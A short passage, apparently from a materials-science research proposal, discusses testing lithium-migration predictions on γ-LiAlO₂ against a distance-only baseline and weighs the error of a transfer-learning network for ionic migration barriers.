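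The comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as a map that highlights every pair of lithium sites close together. γ-LiAlO₂ would be a good test case because its lithium sites form a network in all three directions, but walls of oxygen and aluminium block two of those directions. A map based only on distance would wrongly highlight hops in the blocked directions.

Such a comparison is worthwhile only if the model predicts transport well enough. The network in *Leveraging transfer learning for accurate estimation of ionic migration barriers in solids* is a possible starting point because it can distinguish migration paths within one crystal, which WyFormer's input does not describe. However, the network's average error of 0.261 electronvolts corresponds to a factor of about 24,000 in the rate of a hop at room temperature.
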